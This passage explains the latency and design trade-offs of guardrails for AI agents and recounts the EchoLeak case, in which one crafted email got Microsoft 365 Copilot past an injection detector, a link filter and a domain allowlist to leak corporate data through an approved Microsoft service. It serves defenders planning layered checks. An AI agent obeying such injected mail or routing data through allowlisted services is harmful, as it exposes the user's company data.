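An agent can't safely act until its guardrails have finished. If they run one after another, their delays add up, but if they run in parallel, the agent waits only for the slowest. At the speeds that Jiao and Anderson measured, TACIT and Qwen3Guard would add 51 seconds to a task of 200 tool calls if run in sequence, or 43 seconds if run in parallel, which few people would notice in a long task.

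A judge that reasons before it answers takes longer. At five seconds per call, it would add almost 17 minutes to the same 200-call task. Most of that time can be saved by running a fast check first and sending only the calls it flags to the slow judge. If the fast check flagged 8.5% of calls, as the first stage of Anthropic's judge did on harmless ones, the slow judge would handle 17 calls and add about a minute and a half. But any attack the fast check missed would never reach the slow judge.

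*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can also overload a guard model itself. This can delay every agent that shares the model, so a company has to decide in advance what happens when a check doesn't finish in time. Refusing the call is safer for payments, and the clerk can deal with the delayed invoices. Letting the call through may be acceptable for a ledger query if another rule stops the query from changing anything.

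### One email past several checks

A single message can get past several different kinds of guardrail. In 2025, researchers found a flaw, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. According to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, one crafted email could extract corporate data without the user clicking on anything. The email got past a detector for injected instructions, a filter on outside links and a rule about which websites the application could contact. The website rule failed because the data left through one of Microsoft's own services, which was on the approved list. Claude Cowork's list of approved addresses had the same kind of gap. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and said it had affected no customers.

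The researchers studied each check and wrote one message that passed them all, even though the checks didn't share a blind spot the way several text detectors do. The two-layer arithmetic fits this case poorly because it assumes a fixed set of attacks, some of which happen to get past both detectors. An attacker who can keep testing a stack needs to find only one message that works, and can then send it to many companies.

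Each extra layer still makes that search longer and gives the defender more chances to notice it. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls can be an early sign of an attack. That only helps if somebody looks at the logs. Under the joint guidance, operators should give priority to cases where a guardrail has blocked something.

The rule about dropping privileges would have dealt with EchoLeak more directly. The assistant would have had no access to the company's private files while processing an outsider's email, so it couldn't have leaked them. But it also couldn't have used those files to help an employee answer a genuine customer, which is much of the reason companies buy such an assistant.
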